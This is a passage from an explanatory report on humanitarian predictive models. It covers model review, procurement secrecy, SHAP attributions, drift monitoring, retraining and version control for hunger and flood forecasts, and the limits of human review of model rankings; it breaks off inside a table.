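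2. A technical reviewer records the model's strengths and weaknesses in a Model Evaluation Matrix.
3. The organisation writes down what it will do in response to a prediction.
4. An ethical reviewer lists the ways the model could fail and whom each failure would affect, then recommends how to reduce the most serious risks.
5. The Centre issues a final report.

*Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (2023), from the country's Anticipatory Action Working Group, reports that OCHA wrote the trigger's Model Card and an academic at University College London did the technical review. The forecasts matched rainfall records only weakly in the Maradi and Niamey regions. In parts of the north the correlation was low or even negative, and where it was negative, forecasts of a wetter season tended to come before drier ones. The reviewer also warned that the model might miss local rain shortages,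 and found too little detail on how its developers had turned coarse forecasts into a map with squares about five kilometres across.

Comparing forecasts with rainfall records in each region revealed these weaknesses. A reviewer could test a neural network the same way wherever such records exist, without understanding its calculations.

A separate ethical reviewer judged that missing a drought would be worse than raising a false alarm, because the plan funds only activities that would be useful even in a good year. This is a reason to set the cutoff low, and an agency could explain it to anyone.

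Foresight went through only half the process. The Danish Refugee Council and IBM completed the Model Card, and the UN refugee agency's innovation team, which built Project Jetson, did the technical review. The team found that the model could not capture sudden displacement. The Centre postponed the ethical review because nobody had yet decided how to use the predictions. This was reasonable, because a reviewer can't judge the harm from a false alarm without knowing what action it would trigger. But an agency that later adopts such a model should not assume that the review is complete.

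The framework also depends on developers to submit their models and on agencies to act on the findings, since Poirier presents it as a source of advice in *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*. Developers fill in the Model Card themselves. In Burkina Faso, the Centre's own analysts had built the model that went through the Centre's process, so a reader of that report should check who completed each part. Reviews can also be slow. The one in Niger ran from May 2022 to January 2023, which spanned an entire rainy season. An agency facing a new siege would need an answer much sooner.

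### When a supplier keeps the design secret

Peer review works only if the developers take part, and a company that sells a model may refuse. Haas points out that most aid organisations rely on outside suppliers for their most advanced systems, and that these suppliers often reveal little about what data they used or how they chose it. Access Now's *Private tech, humanitarian problems* found that partnerships between aid agencies and companies were typically opaque, with a widespread lack of public disclosure about procurement.

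Haas wants agencies to examine the composition, quality, origin and relevance of the training data before they buy a system. Coppi (2026) reports in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* that some of the specialists Access Now interviewed doubted whether agencies that already depend on large technology companies could obtain this information or make use of it. One product may contain components from several firms, some of them unknown to the customer.

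An agency may also acquire a model without separately deciding to buy it. The Irish Department of Justice acquired a Microsoft chatbot as part of a larger cloud services contract, so the chatbot had no procurement process of its own. When a human rights group investigated, the department could not produce a data protection assessment. An aid agency could acquire a hunger score in the same way, bundled with mapping software.

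A contract can secure some of the missing information. The toolkit that accompanies the Access Now report, Coppi's *Suggested foundations for a digital service framework in the algorithmic age* (2026), recommends clauses that require suppliers to disclose their use of AI, settle who owns the data and models, assign liability for errors and let the agency leave safely. With these clauses, the agency would know that a model exists and who is liable if it fails, but would not be entitled to know what the model predicts or whose data trained it. The toolkit doesn't present its list as complete, however.

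The main report goes further and urges donors to make aid organisations include explainability requirements in their contracts and sign as few non-disclosure agreements as possible. An agency bound by such an agreement might know why the model underrates herders but be unable to tell them. Coppi leaves open whether lawyers can write terms that suppliers will accept and courts will enforce.

The World Bank's *Abridged Data Protection Annex* gives the purchaser, or an independent auditor, the right to audit a supplier and its subcontractors. Because the annex covers data protection, an auditor could use this right to check how the supplier handles personal data, but probably not how it built a hunger model. An agency could ask for a similar right to check what the model was trained to predict, where the training data came from, how the supplier treated missing values and how the model performed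 in tests for each region. A supplier worried about trade secrets could show the details to an auditor in confidence and let the agency publish the answers that matter to the people affected.

A small charity has little chance of winning such terms alone. Coppi thinks the best way to reduce the risks is for organisations to develop their own open-source systems with trusted suppliers, but accepts that most can't afford this in the near future. The report also recommends that organisations develop tools jointly and share the costs. Several charities that need the same hunger model could at least insist on the same clause.

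If the supplier refuses, an agency that can run the model can still test it from outside, for example by raising the grain price by 10% and checking whether the ranking changes. An agency that receives only a finished map each month can't do this. It can't use SHAP either, because SHAP requires either access to the model's internal structure or the ability to run the model many times. Haas thinks agencies must sometimes be ready to reject a system after weighing it against the alternatives.

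### Dividing a score among the inputs

If the agency does have access and wants to know why the north scored 0.80, it can use SHAP, which applies a formula from game theory. In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each had contributed. Lundberg and Lee applied his method to machine learning in 2017. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for this district and its average score.

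A model might have two inputs, prices and conflict, and an average score, or baseline risk, of 0.30. To compute the SHAP values, the program must determine what the model would predict with only some of the information about the north.

| What the model knows about the north | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| High prices only | 0.50 |
| Conflict only | 0.40 |
| High prices and conflict | 0.80 |

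High prices add 0.20 if they come first (from 0.30 to 0.50), but 0.40 if conflict is already included (from 0.40 to 0.80). Neither order is more correct, so Shapley's method takes the average, which is 0.30. Conflict adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, an average of 0.20. The two averages add up to 0.50, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

For any number of inputs, the contribution of input i is:

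φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it knows only the inputs in S. The last bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i, and the Σ means that the results for every group are added up. With two inputs, each share is 1/2:

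prices = ½ × (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.30

conflict = ½ × (0.40 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.20

The finished chart doesn't show how much the effect of each input depends on the other. On their own, prices add 0.20 and conflict adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, perhaps because families can cope with expensive food until fighting also stops them from working. SHAP splits that 0.20 equally between the two inputs, so the chart shows only "prices 0.30, conflict 0.20".

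Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so most methods can only estimate the result. For models made of decision trees, a shortcut called TreeSHAP calculates it exactly. Machefer and colleagues therefore chose a tree-based model for their analysis, although another model had predicted slightly better.

Another difficulty is deciding how to calculate a prediction when some of the model's inputs are treated as unknown. A common solution, which Machefer and colleagues used, is to fill in those inputs with values from the training data and average the resulting predictions. The program may therefore combine the north's grain price with the conflict record of a peaceful town in Guatemala. Some of these combinations have never existed, and the model's predictions for them may be poor.

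The southern elders want to know why the north came before the south, but a SHAP chart compares the north with an average district. An analyst can get closer to an answer by subtracting the south's chart from the north's. Suppose that in the south, prices contribute 0.05 and conflict 0.30, for a score of 0.65. The north is then 0.25 higher because of prices and 0.10 lower because of conflict, which accounts for its lead of 0.15. This works only if both charts use the same baseline.

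### Why an important input may not be a cause

Readers may naturally conclude from the north's chart that high prices are the main cause of its hunger. Machefer and colleagues tested whether such conclusions are safe by comparing SHAP results with estimates of cause and effect.

They calculated SHAP values for nearly 75,000 predictions, each for one district in one month between January 2023 and May 2024. They used two models, one trained on IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades and one on FEWS NET grades, and kept the cases in which at least one model predicted a crisis. For each input, they averaged the size of its contributions, whether these raised or lowered the predicted risk. They rescaled the results so that a typical input scores roughly 1, so the figures show only relative importance, not percentage points.

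To estimate causes, the researchers looked for bad months, when something such as prices or fighting was at least one standard deviation worse than normal for that district. They estimated how much a bad month raised the chance of phase 3 or worse three months later, compared with other months in the same place. Fighting might break out during a drought that would have caused hunger anyway, so they allowed for the weather and other common causes. They combined a model of how likely a crisis was in given circumstances with a model of how likely a bad month was. The estimate is sound if either model is right, provided the researchers measured the common causes that matter.

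These results cover six of the 20 inputs, with effects measured against IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades. ACLED and UCDP are the study's two conflict databases.

| Input | SHAP importance | Rank | Effect of a bad month on crisis risk, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food price level | 2.71 | 1 | +0.4 | −0.5 to 1.4 |
| Annual rainfall | 1.63 | 3 | +1.9 | 0.6 to 3.2 |
| Food price spike | 0.59 | 12 | +1.0 | 0.1 to 1.8 |
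| Soil moisture | 0.41 | 15 | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Conflict events (ACLED) | 0.35 | 17 | +1.7 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| Conflict events (UCDP) | 0.16 | 20 | +4.9 | 3.1 to 6.8 |

The food price level was the most important input for prediction but had no detectable effect. The largest effect came from UCDP's count of conflict events, which was the least important input for prediction.

Machefer and colleagues consider this mismatch largely a result of how the methods work. SHAP gives high scores to stable inputs that help a model distinguish risky places from safe ones. If food is always expensive in places where people are usually hungry, its price helps the model identify those places, even if another month of high prices changes little. The causal method depends on sudden changes within a place. Fighting can be rare but do great damage, and an input that matters in few predictions gets a low average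 SHAP score. The number of people already displaced, which ranked seventh, also gave the model information about long wars.

The finding about prices is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had few comparable cases. For 89% of the observations, the circumstances made a bad month for prices either almost certain or almost impossible. The researchers treated an effect as impossible to estimate once that figure reached 95%. With the FEWS NET grades it was 97%, so they gave no estimate. The study's failure to detect an effect of high prices therefore does not show that they have none. Sudden price spikes and rainfall did seem to matter, but only with the IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades.

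The results for conflict are stronger because they hold for both databases and both sets of grades. A bad month raised the risk by 2.1 points for ACLED events and 3.4 points for UCDP events when measured against the FEWS NET grades.

Even so, the researchers warn that causes they did not measure could account for some of these effects. They report E-values, which show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain an effect away. The E-value for UCDP events was 1.42, so a hidden factor could account for the whole 4.9 points if it made both a violent month and a later crisis 1.42 times as likely. A siege could easily have effects this large, because an army that surrounds a town brings fighting and also turns back the grain trucks. Across the effects the study identified, the E-values ranged from about 1.2 to 1.4 against IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades and from 1.5 to 2.0 against FEWS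 NET grades. Machefer and colleagues call the estimates only moderately robust.

They recommend SHAP for interpreting forecasts, and causal estimates for deciding what kind of help to prepare. They also describe conflict events as something organisations can act on, which is true only in a limited sense, because an aid agency can move food closer when a battle begins but can't stop the battle.

### What an analyst can read from the chart

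The north's chart gives an analyst good reason to check some data first. Prices contributed most to the score, so the analyst should call a trader to check the reported grain price. If the high figure was a typing error and the real price is normal, the analyst should run the model again instead of subtracting 0.30 from the score. In the example, correcting the price lowers the risk by 0.40, to 0.40, because it also removes the extra risk that high prices and conflict create together.

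A series of charts can also show when a model has begun to respond to something new. In Palestine, the contribution of conflict rose by 79% in October 2023. If fighting broke out in the north and the region's chart did not change, an analyst would have reason to suspect that the conflict data had stopped arriving.

But the agency can't infer from the chart that cheaper grain would reduce hunger in the north, or by how much. The chart shows how the score depends on the data, and the score may depend on prices only because expensive places tend to be poor for other reasons. Nor is the chart evidence that the score is right, since SHAP can divide any prediction among its inputs, whether or not the prediction is correct. The agency can honestly tell the southern elders, "The model put the north first mainly because of the grain prices recorded there," but the chart doesn't justify telling them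 that the north is hungrier because grain is expensive.

### Faithful explanations

Some advocates of explicability in humanitarian AI want agencies to judge explanations by their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they represent the process behind a prediction. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a short account of a complex model always leaves something out.

This is a sensible aim, but it is hard to test. Opaque models leave no readable record of their reasoning to compare with the explanation, so testers usually change an input and see whether the score responds as the explanation implies. In the example, resetting prices to normal lowers the north's risk by 0.40, but SHAP attributes only 0.30 to prices. Resetting conflict lowers it by 0.30, but SHAP attributes only 0.20 to conflict. A tester who expected the figures to match would call the chart unfaithful, even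 though the program had applied Shapley's formula correctly. One who checked only the order of the inputs would pass it, because prices come first either way. An agency that requires "faithful explanations" in a contract therefore has to specify the test.

A faithful explanation can still describe a prediction based on bad data. The besieged district scored only 0.5 after the developers had filled the gaps in its data, and a faithful explanation would attribute all of that score to prices and none to violence. Someone at headquarters might find that reassuring, but a local analyst who knew about the siege would realise from it that data on the fighting was missing.

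### Monotonicity and the minefield

The same advocates also ask for monotonicity. A model is monotonic in an input if changing that input in one direction, with everything else fixed, never moves the output the wrong way. The three-term score is monotonic in violence, because another attack can only raise it. Developers can impose this condition on many tree-based models during training, so a model can be monotonic even if nobody can follow its calculations.

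The advocates give the example of a system that recommends the shortest path to a place where an agency is handing out aid. If a report then warns that there may be landmines on that path, they expect a non-monotonic model to weigh the report against other factors in a way that is hard to predict, whereas they expect even the faintest warning to always set off a safety procedure in a monotonic model.

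Monotonicity does not guarantee that. Suppose the system gives each path a penalty and recommends the path with the lowest:

penalty = length in kilometres + 10 × probability of mines

The system gives each path a penalty equal to its length in kilometres plus 10 times the probability of mines, and recommends the path with the lower penalty. If one path is 3 kilometres long, the other is 6, and neither has any reported mines, it recommends the shorter one. If a new report then puts the probability of mines on the shorter path at 20%, that path's penalty rises to 3 + 10 × 0.20 = 5, which is still below 6, so the system keeps sending families down it. It would switch only if the probability passed 30%. The formula is monotonic, because a higher probability of mines always increases the penalty, but a higher penalty does not always change the recommendation.

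The example requires a veto, a rule that excludes any path with a credible report of mines, however short the path is. A veto needs no machine learning, so Robbins's advice to write known considerations into an ordinary program suits this case well, and everyone who walks the path can understand the rule. But after a long war, almost every path may have an old report against it, and a system that excludes them all leaves families to choose for themselves. An armed group could also close a path by inventing a report. Somebody has to decide which reports are credible, and that decision must also be explained.

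Monotonicity still has more modest benefits in a hunger model. It lets an agency promise the southern elders that another recorded attack will never lower their district's score. It might also prevent mistakes like the one in the pneumonia study, where asthma appeared to make patients safer. Developers have to choose carefully which inputs to constrain, because an increase in some inputs can either raise or lower the risk of hunger. Too little or too much rain ruins a harvest, and a high grain price hurts families who buy food but helps those who sell it.

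The promise holds only if everything else stays the same, so a siege that cuts off reports of attacks could still lower the district's score.

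## How learning and updates change a system

A review of a model covers only the version that the reviewers examined. An agency that approved a hunger model in January may be running different software by June, or the same software in a country where conditions have changed. Developers may have retrained the model on newer data, which keeps its design but changes its parameters, or the supplier may have replaced it with another model. The aid that an agency sends based on the model's predictions can also alter the data used to train the next version.

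Most deployed models are frozen between releases, so their settings stay fixed until somebody trains and releases a new version. A few learn continuously from the data they receive, as many people believe all deployed models do. A frozen model's predictions change from day to day only because its inputs change. Google's flood model updates its memory of recent weather every day, which can look like learning, but its rule for turning that memory into river flow stays the same. Freezing helps accountability because an agency that has kept last spring's inputs can rerun last spring's ranking and get the same result.

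### Frozen models in a changing world

Some of the best evidence on drift comes from the formulas that governments use to decide which households are poor enough for benefits. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock used national surveys from six low- and middle-income countries and found that the accuracy of such formulas fell by about 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year. Programmes typically update them only every five to eight years, and a formula left for eight years can lose 12 to 15 points.

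Aiken and colleagues distinguish two reasons that predictions of poverty become less accurate over time. In model decay, the link between the inputs and poverty changes. For example, a mobile phone is a sign of wealth only while few people own one. In data decay, the records go out of date, as when a family has sold its motorbike since the last visit. A new formula can correct model decay, but correcting data decay requires another visit, which is impossible in a closed district.

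People's judgement also goes out of date, though perhaps more slowly. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) cites research from Burkina Faso in which a formula at first identified poor households better than their own communities did. After one year, the communities' selections were more accurate than the formula's, partly because the communities had given weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty.

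A sudden shock can reduce a model's accuracy more than years of gradual drift. In Afghanistan, poverty rose from 38.3% to 54.5% between the surveys of 2011/12 and 2016/17. In the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, researchers trained four types of model, from linear regression to deep learning, on the earlier survey and applied them to the later one. The models estimated poverty at only 34% to 43%, because they relied on indicators such as housing and education, which barely change when a family loses its income. When the researchers added fast-changing indicators, such as whether a household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week, the linear model's estimate rose to 53.3%. Using a more complex model did not make up for leaving those indicators out. In Rwanda, where living standards were rising, all four types did well without them, so a model's accuracy in calm years is weak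 evidence of how it will do in a crisis.

### Measuring drift

Since outcomes arrive late or never, people who monitor models often check whether the inputs still resemble the training data. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in credit scoring. An analyst sorts an input into bands and compares each band's share of the training data, e, with its share now, a:

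PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the Σ means that the results for all bands are added up. Suppose that an agency sorts its grain price reports into three bands:

| Price band | Share in training data | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |
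| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The result here is just under 0.25, so it would not raise an alarm, although the share of high prices has doubled. *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a guide from the software company Minitab, treats 0.2 as severe, so the same reports would raise an alarm under that threshold.

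Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these levels without regard to how often they give a wrong answer. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a sound cutoff depends on the number of bands and observations. With 30 price reports in each period, chance alone would produce a PSI of 0.24 or more about one time in six. With 1,000 reports per period, it would almost never do so.

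The index also covers only the reports that arrive. If half of the markets in each band stop reporting, the shares remain 50%, 30% and 20%, and the PSI is zero. An agency can fix this by treating "no report" as a separate band. If that band grew from 5% to 50% of markets while the others shrank in proportion, the PSI would be about 1.3.

### What an alarm can mean

Three different causes of higher recorded grain prices would give the same PSI of 0.24. The harvest may have failed, leaving people unable to afford food, in which case the model is receiving the information it needs and its warnings may be right. Traders may have begun to quote the price of a larger sack, which would make the data wrong. Or the currency may have lost value while wages kept pace, so that the prices are correct but no longer indicate as much hunger as before.

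An agency that switched off its model whenever the index passed 0.25 might therefore switch it off just as a famine began. A low index does not guarantee safety either, since the Afghan models failed because their inputs had hardly changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes both points about machine learning in general: drift in the inputs does not show what caused it, and it is only weakly related to the loss of accuracy.

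Researchers have developed alarms that respond only to harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) extends one approach, which tracks disagreement between models. If several models fit the old data equally well but give conflicting predictions for the new data, some must be wrong. WFP could look for such conflicts among the 100 versions of its nowcasting model. But if none of the versions has information about a siege, they may all make the same wrong prediction.

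*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that tracks the error itself and raises an alarm when it exceeds the normal level by more than a set tolerance. With a normal error rate of 15% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would sound above 20%. This is much closer to what an agency wants to know, but it requires at least some true outcomes. In a closed district, the best response to an alarm is probably to phone a trader and ask about the size of the sacks.

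### Retraining on new data

Retraining can correct for drift, but it can also change decisions when nothing in the districts has changed. Suppose developers retrain the three-term score on new data, and the weight on prices falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while the weight on violence rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The north's score falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and the south's rises from 1.1 to 1.4, so the convoy would now go south. If the agency had told the southern elders that they came second because their grain was cheaper, that explanation would no longer hold.

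The new outcomes also come only from the districts that surveyors can still enter. As fighting closes more of the country to them, each round of retraining fits the model more closely to the places that remain open.

Developers then have to decide whether the retrained model is better, usually by testing it on past data. A World Bank competition shows how unreliable this can be. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* explains that participants could check their poverty models against data from 2015 to 2018, but the final test used data from 2022, after the pandemic. Many models implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. Nearly half of the participants did not submit their best model. Only one of those who could have finished in the top ten did. An agency should therefore not switch versions because of a small improvement on old data.

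Developers also have to decide how much old data to keep. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* criticises "memoryless" updating, which discards what earlier surveys revealed, and proposes using the old estimate as the starting point for the new one. In a simplified example, 4,000 households surveyed earlier imply a weight of 0.5 on prices and 1,000 surveyed recently imply 0.8. Counting every household equally gives (4,000 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.8) / 5,000 = 0.56. This is sensible if the difference between the surveys is mostly due to chance. If a war has changed the effect of prices, 0.8 is closer to the truth and the old surveys make the combined estimate too low.

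### Google's second flood model

A supplier can change everything at once by replacing a model. The dispute over Google's first global flood model concerns software that Flood Hub no longer runs. *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* (Cohen, 2024) announced the model's successor in November 2024. Cohen and colleagues published the full evaluation in April 2026, when the new model was already in operation.

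Google added forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model made by Google DeepMind, to the inputs. It also increased the number of river gauges in the training data from 5,680 to nearly 16,000, mainly by adding gauges in Europe and the Americas. The first model had separate networks for past and forecast weather, and Google removed the handover between them, which had sometimes caused a false jump at the start of a forecast. The second model also processes each source of weather data separately and averages the available results, so it can keep working when a source is missing.

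Cohen and colleagues tested both models on 1,223 river basins, using data from 2016 to 2023. They reported a gain of six days of reliable lead time on gauged rivers, meaning those whose own records the model had trained on, and one day on ungauged rivers. On gauged rivers, the new model's forecasts six days ahead were statistically no worse than the old model's same-day estimates. This doesn't mean that warnings will come six days earlier, because when Cohen compared the two models' forecasts in 2024, the gain was two days. The new model did about as well seven days ahead as the old one did five days ahead.

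On ungauged rivers, the improvement came from adding GraphCast's weather forecasts. For forecasts seven days ahead, the old model had a median Nash–Sutcliffe score of 0.37. The new model scored the same without GraphCast, so its new design and the 10,000 extra gauges made no visible difference. With GraphCast, it scored 0.48.

Dai Yamazaki, who refereed the paper by Cohen and colleagues, suspects that the new model had local gauge records for some test rivers where the old model had none. If so, part of the six-day gain comes from those records, and an agency on a river without a gauge would not get that part. The referees and other hydrologists also noted that the paper reports scores only for daily flow in general, not for floods specifically. This is a serious gap because GraphCast made the forecasts less variable, and a model that smooths out extremes may underestimate the peak of a flood.

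### Checking an old trigger against a new model

Nigeria's flood plan for the Benue River in Adamawa State uses thresholds from both GloFAS and Flood Hub, according to Anticipation Hub (2025), a platform for organisations that work on anticipatory action. The plan released $7 million on 8 September 2025. WFP reports that GloFAS had forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki. The same forecast flow may mean something different after GloFAS is upgraded.

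GloFAS itself provides a precedent. When it moved from version 2.1 to 3.1 in May 2021, its simulated flows rose by 43% on average worldwide. Anticipation Hub's *GloFAS v3.1 Launch Webinar* shows that work to test the new version for anticipatory action was still under way at the launch. Hossain, Cloke and colleagues (2023), in *A decision-led evaluation approach for flood forecasting system developments*, later compared the two versions on Bangladesh's largest rivers. These are their results for ordinary floods, one to ten days ahead:

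| River and type of threshold | False warnings, old version | False warnings, new version | Floods detected, old version | Floods detected, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmaputra, fixed | 27% | 34% | 68% | 68% |
| Ganges, fixed | 30% | 50% | 67% | 96% |
| Ganges, adjusted for lead time | 27% | 29% | 56% | 70% |

A global average would not have shown how the upgrade affected each river. On the Ganges, the new version detected nearly every flood, but half of its warnings were false until the researchers adjusted the thresholds. It then detected floods better than the old version and avoided false alarms almost as well. On the Brahmaputra, the upgrade made forecasts worse, and adjusting the thresholds did not help. The old version had been accurate enough there for advising households to prepare, but the new one gave slightly too many false alarms for that.

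An agency that set its trigger using Google's first model needs to recalculate the threshold for the new one. Suppose a 5-year flood on its river was 800 cubic metres per second in the old model and is 700 in the new one. If the agency keeps the trigger at 800, it will fail to act on some of the floods it planned for. It can calculate the new threshold from the new model's simulated flows for 1980 to 2023, which Google has published. If its plan refers to a warning level shown on Flood Hub instead of a flow, it should ask Google whether that level has changed.

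The agency also has to find out how often the new trigger would have been right. Google's archive of past forecasts covers only 2016 to 2023, and eight years contain fewer than two 5-year floods on average. The agency would have to include smaller floods or similar rivers to get a useful number of cases. It should check whether the new model was trained on data from its river. If not, the agency can't count on the six-day gain when planning how much time it has to deliver cash.

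Google's own checks don't replace this work. According to Google's *Example Configuration Files*, its developers test updates on 531 American river basins to make sure performance has not dropped. This is a good way to catch programming errors, but it provides little evidence about performance on the Benue.

### Aid that changes the training data

If developers retrain a model on a record in which aid has made correct warnings look false, its next predictions will be wrong. In the 100 districts, for example, food cut the number of phase 4 emergencies from 60 to 20. Suppose the agency sends food wherever the predicted risk is 40% or more.

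A model retrained on that year's results will estimate a 20% risk for similar districts. That is below the trigger, so the agency sends nothing the following year, and 60 districts reach phase 4. If the developers then retrain on both years, the estimate becomes (20 + 60) / 200 = 40%, and the agency sends food again, although the risk without aid was 60% throughout.

Food aid can also change the inputs. If deliveries lower the local grain price by 1 unit, the three-term score falls by 0.5. The lower score may be correct because people are eating better this month, but if an agency stops the deliveries in response, the price could rise again.

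Developers could add past deliveries to the inputs, but agencies send most food to the hungriest places, so the model might learn to treat deliveries as a sign of hunger. Leaving aided districts out of the training data would remove many of the worst cases. A better approach is to estimate how much the food helped, for example by comparing districts just above and just below the threshold that triggers aid, and to correct the recorded outcomes. This requires a record of what the agency delivered, where and when.

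Aid that reduces flood damage can mislead models later trained on damage reports, though not models of river flow. ReliefWeb's *From Pilot to Policy* reports that after the Adamawa payments, an adviser to Nigeria's vice-president said "we didn't see the usual aftermath of floods". A damage model retrained on that season might wrongly learn that high water there does little harm.

### Changes in the services behind a model

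Even a frozen model can behave differently if one of its data sources changes. Google's flood model uses European weather forecasts, and the hydrologists Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz noted in their comments on the paper that the system producing those forecasts has been upgraded several times.

Commercial language models, which researchers already use to digitise farm reports, carry a similar risk. An agency might go further and use one to count the attacks described in field reports each month, as input to its hunger model. If the supplier updated the language model without changing its name, the new version might count a looted truck as an attack when the old one didn't. Violence would then seem to rise in every district, although neither the fighting nor the hunger model had changed.

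The supplier may not tell the agency about this. Some suppliers let customers choose a dated version, which helps until the supplier retires it. An agency can also keep a fixed set of, say, 200 field reports that its staff have coded by hand and run them through the service every week. If the number of reports on which the service agrees with the staff drops from 184 to 168, the service has probably changed. The test costs little to run, but staff must write new examples when new kinds of event occur in the war.

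### Controlling versions

An agency can protect itself against unannounced changes by keeping a frozen copy of the model, along with the inputs for each prediction. It then has to accept that the model will gradually become less accurate. It also needs the supplier's cooperation, which is easier to get when the code is open. *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) announced that Google had released the code for both of its flood models, so a national flood service could go on running the first one. *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources* (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026) describes the code as a close approximation of the operational system, so forecasts from the released code may not match Flood Hub's exactly.

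A supplier can write a change log with little effort. In its notes on GloFAS version 4, ECMWF lists new flood thresholds and a recalibration at 1,996 gauging stations, and warns of large impacts on the results. But someone at the agency has to read the notes and know which aid plans depend on the old thresholds.

Running the old and new versions side by side shows where they would lead to different decisions. This takes staff time, and a single rainy season may bring no flood to show which version is better. The agency should decide beforehand which version controls the money, or managers can pick whichever result they prefer.

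Re-approval makes someone look at the model again. Welthungerhilfe (2025), a German aid organisation, made its flood plan for communities in Adamawa valid only until April 2026. An expiry date helps, but a supplier can replace a model long before that date, so a new version should also prompt a review. A full review for every small correction would be impractical, since the one in Niger took eight months. An agency could instead rerun its past decisions with the new version and order a full review only if any would have changed.

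Anderson and colleagues want independent auditors to accredit each version of a model used in hunger warnings. This would spare small charities from testing models themselves, though someone would have to pay the auditors. Accreditation could also delay urgent repairs. If developers discover during a siege that their model has been treating missing attack reports as zero, the agency can't wait months for an auditor to approve the correction. It would need a rule that lets it use the repaired version at once, with a public note of the change and an audit afterwards.

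## How far a human decision-maker protects against error

Audits and version checks apply to a model as a whole. Most policies on automated systems guard against mistakes in individual cases by requiring a person to make or approve the decision. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this safeguard as "quickly becoming the default answer" in American government. Anderson and colleagues would apply it to hunger forecasts by requiring an accountable analyst.

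Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made by machines alone, 14 stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concluded from the research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably carry out the oversight these policies assign to them.

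*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who watch and step in when something looks wrong, and people over the loop, who set the goals and review overall results. A head of operations who signs the convoy order is in the loop. In an anticipatory action plan that pays out automatically, the people who agreed on the trigger are over the loop, and may learn of a mistake only after the money has been paid.

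### What a reviewer needs

Suppose that the head of operations must approve the model's ranking before the convoy leaves. This can catch a mistake only if several conditions hold:

- **Independent information.** The reviewer knows something relevant about the districts that the model did not use.
- **Competence.** The reviewer can judge what that information implies about hunger, and knows what the model predicts and where it tends to fail.
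- **Time.** The reviewer can look into a doubtful case before the decision is due.
- **Authority to refuse.** The reviewer can reject the ranking and has something else to do instead.
- **No penalty for refusing.** The reviewer doesn't risk more by disagreeing with the model than by agreeing with it.

Time is often the easiest condition to check. An analyst who has to approve 300 district scores in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If reaching a trader by phone takes half an hour, the analyst could check at most 16 districts that day, with no time for other work. Military operators can have far less time. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes operators of the American Patriot missile system in Iraq who had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three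 people.

Managers can face informal penalties for overriding a model. If the head of operations follows the model and people in the south starve, the agency will report to the donor that it followed its procedure. A manager who overrides the model and turns out to be wrong has to explain a personal decision. Anyone who notices this difference will learn to approve the model's recommendations.

An agency can fix most of these problems with training, more staff or better rules, but it can't easily give a reviewer independent information about a closed district. The reviewer may have only the rainfall, prices and satellite images that went into the model. Some information only looks independent. A donor's briefing that also puts the north first might reassure an analyst who doesn't know that the donor got its ranking from the same model.

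Some reviewers know more than the model, even about a place they can't enter. Anyone who had heard about the siege in the earlier example would know that a score based on zero attacks was wrong, even without knowing how many people were hungry. People who have fled, relatives abroad and truck drivers can supply such information, but it tends to run out as a siege goes on.

### When review adds errors

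A reviewer who catches many mistakes can still make the results worse. Suppose that a model classifies 1,000 cases as crisis or no crisis, and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those errors, but also overrides 45 of the 900 right answers. The number of errors is now:

100 − 40 + 45 = 105

Of the reviewer's 85 overrides, 40 (47%) were right. With two possible answers, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Reporting only the 40 corrections would make the reviewer look more effective than they were.

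The result also depends on the model. If e is the share of cases the model gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides, then:

share of errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The table applies this to three situations, each with 1,000 cases.

| Situation | Model's errors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
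|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
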